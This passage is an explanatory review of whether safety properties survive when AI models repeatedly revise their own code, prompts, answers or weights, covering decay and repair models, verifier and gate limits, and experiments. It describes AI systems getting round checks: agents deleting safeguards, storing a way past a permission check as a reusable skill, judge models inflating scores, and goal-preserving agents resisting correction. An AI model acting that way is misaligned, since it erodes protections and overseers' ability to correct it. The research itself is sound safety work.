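# Whether Safety Properties Survive When AI Models Repeatedly Revise Their Own Work

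## What it means for a safety property to survive revision

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, increasingly revise their own earlier output. A model may draft an answer and then rewrite it, or edit a program it edited the day before, and each version becomes the starting point for the next. A safety test of the first version does not show that the twentieth is still safe.

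Suppose a developer asks a model to improve a login function ten times. The original function checks that the username has a reasonable length and contains only permitted characters. It then looks up the user with a parameterised query, which passes the username to the database as data so that it can't run as a command. It locks the account after five wrong passwords. In round six, the developer asks for tidier code, and the model deletes the username check, which looks redundant next to the parameterised query. Every test still passes. In round eight, the developer asks for a log of failed logins, and the model writes the username directly into it. Strangers can now put unchecked text in the log, although nobody decided to allow this.

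The example is invented, but *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closely matching round six. A model asked to "simplify the code" removed a function named validate_user_input from a program that guarded against malicious database commands. The queries kept their parameters, and two code scanners reported no new vulnerability.

### Terms

A safety invariant is a safety-relevant property that must hold after every revision. Examples are "delete nothing without approval" for an agent (a model that acts through tools) and "all database queries are parameterised" for a program. A revision cycle is one round in which a model changes an existing answer, program, instruction text or set of weights and the result becomes the starting point for the next round; the login function goes through ten of these cycles.

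The word "invariant" comes from computer science, where a loop invariant is a statement that is true before a loop begins and after each pass through it. If a programmer proves that a single pass preserves the statement, the proof covers any number of passes. Such a proof is usually missing for a language model because each revision is sampled from a range of possible outputs, but one can estimate the chance that a revision cycle breaks the property. Developers of self-improving systems still use the term. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes "standing invariants" that developers maintain across every release so that later capabilities cannot undermine earlier guarantees.

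A safety property that holds after the final revision may have been broken earlier. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each chain on a single body of code. On average, 51 percent of chains ended with a program that passed every hidden test, but only 39 percent did so with each request completed in its turn and no passing test broken along the way. A rule such as "delete nothing without approval" needs the stricter kind of measure, which covers every round, because a repair in round 15 does not bring back a file that the agent deleted in round nine.

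Drift is the gradual movement of a property away from its starting value over revision cycles, whatever the cause. The lockout limit might rise from five wrong passwords to eight and later to twenty, each time for a sensible-sounding reason. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses "goal drift" more narrowly, to mean an agent's behaviour diverging from its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. A regression is more abrupt and happens when a behaviour that passed its test before a revision fails it afterward. It would be a regression if a test entered six wrong passwords and the account locked before round four but stayed open after it. The deleted username check is not a regression, because no test covered it.

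A verifier is anything that judges a revision, such as a test suite, a scanner that searches code for known patterns of weakness, a second model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves the word for judges with a guarantee of soundness, such as a checker of formal proofs. The wider sense is more practical here because many revision loops have no judge with that guarantee. A verifier often returns a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In the login example, the share of tests passed was a proxy for whether the function worked and kept intruders out, but it stayed at 100 percent while the protection weakened.

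The harness is the prompts, notes, tools and rules around a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. A coding assistant's harness includes the file of project instructions that the assistant loads at the start of every session, which may contain a rule such as "delete nothing without approval".

### What a model may revise, and what carries over

How long a safety property stays damaged depends on where the damage is. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's reusable state into weights, memory and context, tools and skills, and workflow, and treats program files as part of the environment. But a login function can lose its username check without any change to the agent, so it is better to count five things that can be revised: the answer, the code, the working context, the harness and the weights.

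An answer is the most short-lived of these. Revising one doesn't change the model's weights, so earlier drafts carry over only while they remain in the prompt. When the conversation ends, they are lost unless somebody saves the text.

Self-critique is the usual way to revise an answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it in light of the comments, without additional training. Each rewriting prompt includes the task and all earlier drafts and comments, so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough. Even within four rounds, one quality could improve while another declined, so when the task was to invent acronyms, Madaan and colleagues had the model score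 several qualities separately and used the scores to choose among the drafts.

Code files carry over to the next cycle, along with any tests, comments and version history. The conversation in which the model wrote them often does not, and the reasons for each choice are lost with it. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, each request opened a new conversation on the code left by the previous one. One agent had to redesign some decorators, which are wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It searched the project's history for older expectations, found that the decorators had first appeared in the latest commit, and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That commit was the agent's own work on request eight, and two tests from that request then failed.

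The working context is everything the model has in front of it during a task: the conversation, the output of its tools, and its plan. Long tasks outgrow the available space, so many agents use compaction, in which the model replaces its long working history with a summary it writes itself. An approval rule that a user stated once, early on, lasts only if each successive summary includes it. Summarising may also change the rule. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarising can turn a user's preference into a stronger one than the user ever expressed.

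Changes to the harness carry over into every later task until someone edits them again, while each task's conversation starts afresh. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high task score with it and applies it again in later work. The initial failure is the same, but it persists only in the second agent.

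Training changes the model's weights, and those changes carry over into every later conversation, whereas prompts and working context are reset. A person can read a harness line by line and see that a rule has been removed, but nobody can look up a rule in the weights that way, so the only practical check is to test the model's behaviour again. Two training methods recur in the experiments on repeated rounds.

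*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The reward model's score is a proxy score in the sense above, and Lambert warns that optimisation against it easily goes too far. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages.

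Constitutional revision uses self-critique in training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts that invite harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticised its answer under a written principle drawn at random each round, and rewrote it. Only the original prompt and the rewritten answer went on to the next round, so the procedure could repeat any number of times. Bai and colleagues then trained a model on the final rewritten answers. A further stage resembled RLHF, except that a model, not people, judged harmlessness. The revisions aimed at safety and made answers progressively less harmful, so repetition alone is no reason to expect safety to decay.

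### Why a small loss per cycle matters

If each cycle breaks a property with probability *p*, and nothing ever restores it, the property survives *n* cycles with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.02, that gives 0.67 after 20 cycles and 0.45 after 40. A reviewer who looked at only one cycle might reasonably find its 98 percent success rate acceptable. If five independent properties each carry the same 2 percent risk per cycle, the probability that all five survive 20 cycles is only 0.13.

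A rate of 0.02 is close to the rates measured in experiments. Across the three models that Chen, Bian and colleagues compared over ten-round chains, between 1.9 and 3.4 percent of steps raised the scanner's count of vulnerabilities. Compounding at a constant rate also closely fits the coding chains of Cuadron and Gupta. From each model's average rate of first failures, the formula predicts that 29 to 57 percent of chains will get through 20 requests without a miss or a broken test, and the observed shares were 28 to 56 percent. The failures in those coding chains were of ordinary function, though, and safety properties may break at other rates.

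Both assumptions in the formula are doubtful. Revision does sometimes restore a lost property. At the step rates just given, 17 to 29 percent of the ten-round chains should have had at least one rise in vulnerabilities, yet only 4 to 11 percent ended with more serious vulnerabilities than they began with. Either other steps removed vulnerabilities or the rises clustered in a few chains. A fuller account therefore needs a repair rate as well as a damage rate.

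The simple formula also assumes that the chance of losing a safeguard stays the same from cycle to cycle. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar constant rate for agent failures per minute of human working time, which would give each agent a half-life. He has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data, success rates plotted against task length, cannot support that conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve because agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy. A mixture of programs can have the same effect in revision. Suppose half of all programs lose a safeguard with probability 0.04 per cycle and the other half never lose it. The average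 loss rate starts at 0.02, but the share of programs that keep the safeguard is 0.72 after 20 cycles and 0.60 after 40, compared with 0.67 and 0.45 if the rate stayed at 0.02. The formula is therefore a reason to measure long chains of revisions, but it cannot reliably replace those measurements.

### Three outcomes that studies often merge

Sometimes a revision removes a safety property and a test detects the loss. For example, if an account no longer locks, the lockout test fails and the developer can return to the previous version. This is the least worrying case, provided that somebody runs the test and acts on the result.

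A property may also be lost without any test detecting it. Chen, Bian and colleagues describe latent security degradation, in which a revision removes or weakens a protective element without triggering any of the scanner's rules. In one of their comparisons, a loop rejected every revision that added a scanner finding. No chain got worse by the scanner's count, but 20.8 percent did according to a second model that read the code for missing defences. The second model also makes mistakes, but a gap this large means that a study's answer depends heavily on which verifier it used. Whether a loss can be detected also depends on who has the tests. Cuadron and Gupta use the term "silent miss" for work that an agent submits although it fails the hidden tests for that request, a failure that the researchers can see but the agent cannot.

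In other cases the property still holds, but with fewer safeguards behind it. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied an assistant whose notes contained login credentials for several people, and whose harness had four overlapping rules against using the wrong credentials. In one run the loop deleted three of the rules. With the model used throughout the loop, the assistant still misused credentials in only 2.5 percent of test runs, under the 5 percent limit that So and colleagues had set. With a weaker model in the same harness, it misused them in 57.5 percent. They measure the lost protection as a reduction in margin, which is roughly the number of further safeguards that can fail before harm appears.

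Which of these outcomes occurred depends on which property we check. Round six of the login example broke the property "every username passes a check before use", and no test detected this. The property "no username can act as a database command" survived, but it now depends only on the parameterised query. A study that recorded only successful break-ins would have missed both changes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

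*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a program can rewrite every part of its own source, then some sequence of rewrites removes any safety rule written there, including the code that enforces the rule. Unconditional protection must therefore be kept where the program cannot write. The proof shows that such a sequence exists, but it does not estimate how often real systems follow one, or how soon. Older proofs about agents that preserve their goals through self-modification have a similar limit. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that they concern idealised agents.

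A controlled experiment can show what causes a change in safety. Gong and colleagues recommend starting two copies of a system from the same state, freezing a chosen kind of update in one while the other keeps updating, and judging both by the same outside standard. Any difference in safety then comes from that kind of update. So, Liu and Long deliberately deleted one safeguard per round to see which deletions the loop would keep. Shukla and Joshi (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, compared four prompting styles using 400 code samples and 40 rounds of requested improvements. These experiments take place in artificial settings. The programs in the *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* experiments, for example, were single files averaging 124 lines, and nobody depended on them.

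Observing deployed systems reveals losses of safety properties that occur with real users and real data. The causes of a loss are hard to separate, because the model, the harness, the users' requests and the tests may all change from one month to the next. The date of a loss can also be uncertain, since a failure that testers discover in the newest version may have been present in older ones, where nobody had looked for it, as Gong and colleagues note. None of this evidence has yet settled the hardest case, in which no human input reaches a loop's goals, feedback, updates or actions. Whether such a loop can preserve a safety property across cycles remains open, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

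## What theory predicts about repeated revision

The survival formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ leaves out repair. Adding repair gives a two-state model, in which each item (an answer, a program or a plan) is either good or bad, and a revision can make a good item bad or a bad item good. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to agents that check and rewrite their own plans.

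### Repair and damage in balance

Let *Q* be the share of good items. The repair rate *a* is the chance that one revision fixes a bad item, and the damage rate *b* is the chance that it breaks a good one. If the model revises everything once, the good items afterward are the good ones that it left intact plus the bad ones that it fixed:

next *Q* = *Q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *Q*)*a*

The share stops changing when losses, *bQ*, equal gains, *a*(1 − *Q*). That happens at *Q* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the fixed point. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − *a* − *b*, so the share closes in on it from any start. (If *a* + *b* exceeds 1, the share overshoots and swings from side to side as it closes in.)

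Suppose *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1. The fixed point is 0.8, and each round halves the distance to it. A collection that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.65 and then 0.725, while one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.85 and then 0.825. The same model improves poor work and harms work that is already good. This is a problem for safety properties because developers usually start revising from a version that has passed its safety tests. Its share of good items is near 1, above almost any fixed point, so the early rounds lower it.

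If nothing ever restores a lost property, *a* = 0 and the fixed point is zero. The share then decays as (1 − *b*)ⁿ, the survival formula again. Silent losses come close to this case. In the login example, no failing test prompted the model to restore the deleted username check.

The share of good items can also stay steady while many individual items change. At the fixed point of 0.8, each round breaks 8 percent of all items and repairs another 8 percent. An item that starts good has only a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of staying good through all 20 rounds. A rule such as "delete nothing without approval" has to hold in every round, so whether it does depends only on the damage rate, and a high repair rate doesn't help.

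The fixed point also shows whether an item would benefit from another revision. If the item is good with probability *q*, the expected gain is (1 − *q*)*a* − *qb*, which is positive only when *q* is below the fixed point, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Wu and colleagues, who build a stopping rule on this comparison, measured fixed points from 0.954 in a favourable setting down to 0.289 in a stress setting with mismatched prompts. An item with a 70 percent chance of being good is therefore worth revising again in the favourable setting but not in the stress setting.

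Like the survival formula, this model assumes that its rates are constant across rounds and the same for every item. Wu and colleagues treat constant rates as an approximation over a few rounds.

### What an acceptance rate reveals

Developers rarely know *Q*. They know how many items their verifier accepts. Let *f* be the chance that the verifier accepts a bad item and *r* the chance that it rejects a good one. The accepted share is *Q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *Q*)*f*, which rearranges to:

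acceptance rate = *f* + *JQ*, where *J* = 1 − *f* − *r*

*J* measures how well the verifier distinguishes good items from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts good and bad items at the same rate, and negative for one that is worse than chance.

With *f* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, *J* is 0.7, so a fall in quality from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the acceptance rate from 0.83 to 0.76. As long as the error rates stay fixed and *J* is positive, expected acceptance and true quality move in the same direction. Expected acceptance can rise while quality falls only if the error rates change during the loop or the verifier is worse than chance, which makes *J* negative. Wu and colleagues write that either drifting error rates or a low *J* can cause this, but under their identity a low *J* does so only if it is negative. A low positive *J* makes acceptance less sensitive to quality, so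 random noise in a small sample can hide a decline, but the expected acceptance rate still falls.

If quality falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while *f* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the acceptance rate increases from 0.83 to 0.87. *f* can rise even if the verifier stays the same, because the verifier's error rates also depend on the items it receives. If a loop keeps fixing the flaws that a scanner reports, the remaining bad programs are increasingly those with flaws the scanner cannot detect, so *f* rises toward 1.

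Many loops revise only the items that the verifier rejects. Bad items go back for revision with probability 1 − *f* and good ones with probability *r*, so the effective repair rate is *a*(1 − *f*) and the effective damage rate is *br*. With the numbers used so far (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1, *f* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1), the fixed point rises from 0.8 to 0.97. Even a mediocre verifier can therefore help a lot, provided its errors are independent from one round to the next. For a kind of loss that the verifier never detects, *f* is 1 and the effective repair rate is zero, so those losses again follow plain decay, although more slowly.

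### A limit on acceptance gates

An acceptance gate compares each revision with the previous version and accepts or rejects the revision. If a gate accepts an unsafe edit 5 percent of the time, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 unsafe edits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. For 100 unsafe edits, the chance is over 99 percent. In a loop that never ends and keeps producing unsafe edits, any constant error rate eventually leads to failure. To prevent this, the gate would have to become stricter over time, but a stricter gate also rejects more good edits.

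Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can tighten fast enough to limit unsafe edits and still let the system improve. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe edit at step *n*, and *u*ₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, which limits the expected number of unsafe edits accepted and leaves some chance that none ever is. The sum of all the *u*ₙ must be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting safe edits.

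The main theorem is that no gate can meet both requirements if δₙ falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1, given three assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe edits overlap in whatever features the gate measures. Any region of those features that contains some safe edits also contains some unsafe ones.
- The overlap is not too thin. Formally, the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, must be finite at some order above *p*/(*p* − 1).
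- The distributions of safe and unsafe edits stay the same from step to step.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which gives *u*ₙ ≤ *C*δₙ^β, where *C* is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. With δₙ = 1/*n*² and β = 3/4, useful acceptance is at most *C*/*n*^1.5. The sum of that series is finite, so the gate will almost surely stop accepting improvements at some point.

Scrivens acknowledges an exception when δₙ falls more slowly, for example as 1/(*n* ln² *n*). Its sum is still finite, and the best possible gate may meet both requirements. An appendix extends the theorem to distributions that change over time and states it for every finite risk total. But the last step of that proof bounds useful acceptances by a quantity that grows with the number of steps, so the extension holds only for risk that falls quickly.

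Scrivens also has a more practical result for loops that end, as real ones do. Over *N* steps with total risk *B*, the number of safe edits a gate can expect to accept is at most *N* times the best acceptance rate achievable at a risk of *B*/*N* per step. Suppose the gate's scores for safe and unsafe edits follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With *B* = 1, the ceiling is 9 safe edits over 100 steps and 87 over a million. The same formula, applied to a 20-round loop with a total risk of 0.1, allows about one safe edit over the 20 rounds, or 13 if the curves are three standard deviations apart. For loops of ordinary length, then, the quality of the gate's evidence matters far more than the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity.

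Scrivens avoids the theorem by constructing a gate based on proof. A sound proof checker accepts only safe edits, so δₙ is zero at every step. For changes to a model's weights, the method starts from weights already proved safe with margin *m* and finds an upper bound *L* on how much behaviour changes per unit of change in the weights. Any weights closer than *m*/*L* to the starting point must then be safe, so the gate only has to measure the distance. The theorem does not apply because the region the gate accepts contains no unsafe edits, which violates the overlap assumption.

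The drawback is that, although such a gate can go on accepting changes forever, they must all stay inside one small ball around the starting weights unless somebody proves a new centre safe. Scrivens calculates that the ball has room for 3.5 training steps in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 2.3 in a model with the dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. In a test on GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes inside a ball were safe, but "safe" meant only that the model still predicted ordinary text reasonably well, and Scrivens estimated *L* from samples instead of proving it. It is hard to see what the margin would be for a rule such as "delete nothing without approval".

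Scrivens also lists simpler ways to avoid the problem. Developers can restrict revisions beforehand to a set they know to be safe, or keep the loop short enough that the ceiling leaves room for useful work.

Real loops only partly satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The overlap assumption is plausible, since deleting a redundant check can look much like deleting a necessary one in a code review. But the theorem covers continuous changes to weights, while edits to code, prompts and notes are discrete, and Scrivens warns that the result may not carry over directly. The assumption of stable distributions is even less likely to hold, because some systems now revise their own improvement procedure, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that such changes can invalidate earlier verification. The theorem is best taken as a reason to distrust a fixed gate in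 a very long loop, but it does not estimate when a particular gate will fail.

### What self-rewarding training converges to

A theorem about one type of training loop with no outside verifier sounds encouraging. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a language model that trains repeatedly on its own judgement. In each round, the model writes two answers to each of *n* sampled prompts. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Training then shifts probability toward the higher-reward answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the current model.

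The model's confidence converges. Fu and colleagues measure it with κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A κ of 1 means total certainty, and a large κ means the probability is spread thinly over many answers. They prove that κ approaches a fixed level and that the influence of its starting value shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With enough samples per round, the final model puts nearly all its probability on its own top answer for most prompts. The bound on the share of exceptions falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples per round.

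The theorem requires that training can reach the ideal updated model. It also requires that, on every prompt and in every round, the top answer has at least some minimum probability *c* and leads the runner-up by a fixed margin. The minimum also applies to the starting model, which weakens the result considerably because the starting κ is then, by definition, at most 1/*c*. The error bound is the sum of a term in √κ, which extra rounds remove, and a term in 1/√*c*, which remains. Since the removable term is never the larger of the two, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. This is much weaker than Fu and colleagues' description of the process as robustly overcoming a poor start.

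Even a stronger version of the theorem would not be about safety. The model converges to the answer it favours, and the proof includes no human preference or safety rule. Fu and colleagues note that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference.

Repeated updates can make a mostly safe model harmful. Without sampling error, each update raises every answer's probability to some power above 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the power is 2 and, on some dangerous prompt, the model gives a probability of 0.1 to each of seven differently worded refusals and 0.3 to one harmful answer. It refuses 70 percent of the time. The harmful answer's probability rises to 0.56 after one round and 0.92 after two, because repeated updates concentrate probability on the single most likely answer. If that answer had been a refusal, the same process would eventually have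 made the model safer.

The theorem doesn't cover loops in which the model grades answers against written principles, as in the final stage of Constitutional AI. The principles add information from outside the model's own probabilities, so the loop may converge to something else.

### Agents that keep their own goals

Older formal work concerns agents that plan ahead and choose how to modify themselves. The usual argument is that such an agent will protect its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds.

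Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its interface. The bug would let it replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always returns the top score. What the agent does depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. It makes the replacement, because every future then gets the top score.
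- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its current function but does not predict that a modification will change its later moves. It is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its current function and does predict its changed behaviour. It leaves the function alone, because its future self would play worse chess.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of a realistic agent does as well as the first, judged by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, fully knows what each modification does, and has beliefs and a utility function that don't depend on the modifications themselves. It doesn't show that the system stays safe, because the agent keeps its original goal even if the designers made a mistake in it, and will then resist their attempts to correct it.

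Both failures have counterparts in ordinary revision loops. In selection, a safeguard disappears because removing it raises the score that decides what is kept, much as the hedonistic agent gains by its replacement. In neutral drift, a safeguard disappears by chance because removing it barely changes that score. A language model tidying a login function is probably closest to the ignorant agent, since the task doesn't require it to predict how deleting a safeguard will affect later rounds.

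Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect optimisation. Their agent can earn up to 1 unit of utility per step and values each step at γ times the one before, so its maximum total is 1/(1 − γ). Its initial plan falls short of the best possible one by at most ε. A loss of size *d* at step *t* counts for only γᵗ⁻¹*d* at the start, so the agent may accept a modification that will eventually make it lose ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the initial shortfall is 0.1% of the maximum, but the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps and reaches the maximum after about 690.

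This is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to it but do not predict that typical agents will. They also assume that no human ever corrects the agent. They find that mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect optimisation. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is slightly off loses at most a fixed amount of value, however long it runs.

An agent faces a further difficulty when its successors are smarter than it is. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) point out that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. A less intelligent agent must therefore reason about its successor in general terms, which standard expected utility theory does not model. Fallenstein and Soares review work on agents that do this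 by formal proof, but they doubt that real agents would rely on proof alone.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) is the main example of that work. A tiling agent approves building agents much like itself, so that its goals repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in some formal system that the action is safe. To approve a successor that uses the same rule and system, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents this, because a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can already prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

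Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for them. One result covers an agent that chooses its entire future policy in a single calculation, in a world where rewards depend only on outward behaviour. The proof is easy because the agent has no later decisions to trust. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, they must also assume that its separate decisions never work against one another. They call this unsatisfying because the assumption supplies most of what the proof was meant to establish.

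Both results show only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. If keeping a safeguard and removing it are equally good by the agent's standards, the agent may still remove it, so neutral drift remains possible. Demski and colleagues add that a property rarely persists on its own, because everything the argument relies on must persist too. For "delete nothing without approval", that would include whatever the system uses to decide what counts as a deletion and who can approve one.

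## Experiments on models that revise their own text

Repeated revision made text safer in some experiments and steadily damaged it in others. Both results are consistent with the two-state model, in which quality moves toward the fixed point from above or below. Most safety experiments began with harmful answers and so mainly measured repair, while the largest editing experiment began with sound documents and measured damage.

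### Revising harmful answers

Bai and colleagues began constitutional revision with a model trained only to be helpful, so its first answers to harmful prompts were usually harmful. Each of the 16 principles included a request to critique the answer and a request to revise it. Some principles covered harm in general, and others covered a particular kind of harm. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, about three-quarters of which a model had written.

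The average harmlessness score, assigned by a reward model, rose with every revision. When Bai and colleagues read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was less obvious. They warn that the scores become less reliable at higher values, where the later revisions fall. The evidence that revision reduces harm is therefore much stronger for the first round than for the three after it.

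Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but the revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and just asked for a rewrite, small models did worse, but large models did almost as well as before. This suggests that a capable model can follow the revision request without an accurate critique, because the request already lists the kinds of content to remove.

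Helpfulness scores fell with each revision, although a combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness rose. It is hard to tell how much of the fall was a real loss of helpfulness, because the prompts asked for harmful help and an answer that gives less of it will look less helpful. Bai and colleagues found that the revised answers were rarely evasive. They trained a new model on the revisions, mixing in unrevised answers to ordinary requests so that it would stay helpful. It was still less helpful than two models trained with RLHF.

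Self-critique depends on the model noticing the harm, which smaller models cannot always do. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' refusals with abliteration, a technique that removes one direction from a model's internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts and criticised and rewrote each answer once.

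The two models based on Meta's Llama improved most. One of them, a reasoning model, produced no harmful revised answers in several of the six harm categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved little, mainly because their critiques missed the harm. Some critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but added a warning instead of removing the harmful content.

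These differences may be due as much to abliteration as to self-critique. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent after abliteration, close to chance, while Llama's fell by less than a point. Qwen still scored between 67 and 88 percent on multiple-choice safety questions. It could often pick out harm from a list of options, but it missed harm in open-ended reviews of its own answers.

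Chacón Menke and Phan also saw a little damage to good answers while they were adjusting their prompts. Some wordings led the models to flag harmless answers and change them. The researchers prevented this by listing the kinds of harm explicitly and recommending refusal only "if necessary".

A well-targeted critique may matter more than extra rounds of revision. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu et al., 2026) used French criminal law in place of a constitution. A classifier first sorted adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests, into five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud and abuse of vulnerable people. The model under test answered each prompt, criticised its answer against the penal code articles for that theme, and revised it once. For comparison, Delage and colleagues put the same first answers through four rounds of constitutional revision.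 GPT-5 was the main judge and Gemini 2.5 Flash the second.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 answers that GPT-5 judged harmful at each point, with Gemini's figure in parentheses.

| Model revising its answers | First answer | After four constitutional rounds | After one round with legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 (66.3) | 14.5 (19.2) | 3.6 (9.4) |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3 (66.0) | 14.9 (19.2) | 5.0 (6.8) |
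| Mistral 7B | 80.6 (94.1) | 29.5 (42.8) | 21.8 (30.3) |

One round of revision with the relevant law did better than four rounds with randomly drawn principles, for every model and according to both judges. It also took less than half the time. But the legal method's revision prompt is also longer and forbids harmful content even in fiction, and harmful requests are often framed as fiction. The result therefore shows only that extra rounds may achieve less than better instructions, not that they are useless.

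The experiment shows little about whether the revised answers were still useful. Delage and colleagues told the judges to give each answer a combined score, which would fall if the answer became evasive or irrelevant. But for every model, method and judge, the combined score and the percentage of harmful answers add up to exactly 100, so the combined score contains no separate information about usefulness.

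The legal articles also did not protect the tone of the answers or cover every prompt. In early trials, the revised answers could seem strict and almost rude, so Delage and colleagues added a requirement for empathy to the revision prompt. Some prompts, including ones about assisted murder and sexually explicit content, fit none of the five themes, so the method had no articles to apply to them, and the main test excluded them.

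### When the writer is also the judge

Delage and colleagues used GPT-5 as an outside judge, but many revision loops rely on the model's own ratings of its work. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared such ratings with those of human readers. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay using the scores and suggestions. The loop ran for five rounds.

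Both copies had a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Pan and colleagues gave the same rubric to 23 human annotators who had studied or taught the humanities. Three annotators scored each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same chain of revisions.

The judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher. In the last round, human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Only grammar kept improving according to both. For the other three qualities, human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few.

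A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, shown one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the judge was not simply lenient. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was larger when the author and judge both saw the same three previous rounds than when both saw only one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

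Here acceptance rose while quality fell, which is possible in theory when a verifier's error rates change during the loop. Having a fresh copy of the model do the scoring is an easy precaution, and a more capable model may also help. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but by less, and human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, and 23 essays is a small sample, so the amount of inflation may differ in current systems.

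The essay rubric included no safety property, but a separate experiment from the same year, led by Alexander Pan, measured one. A model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. That looks like selection, since a harsher tweet may well attract more attention, but the experiment used simulated people instead of real readers.

### Documents that models edit many times

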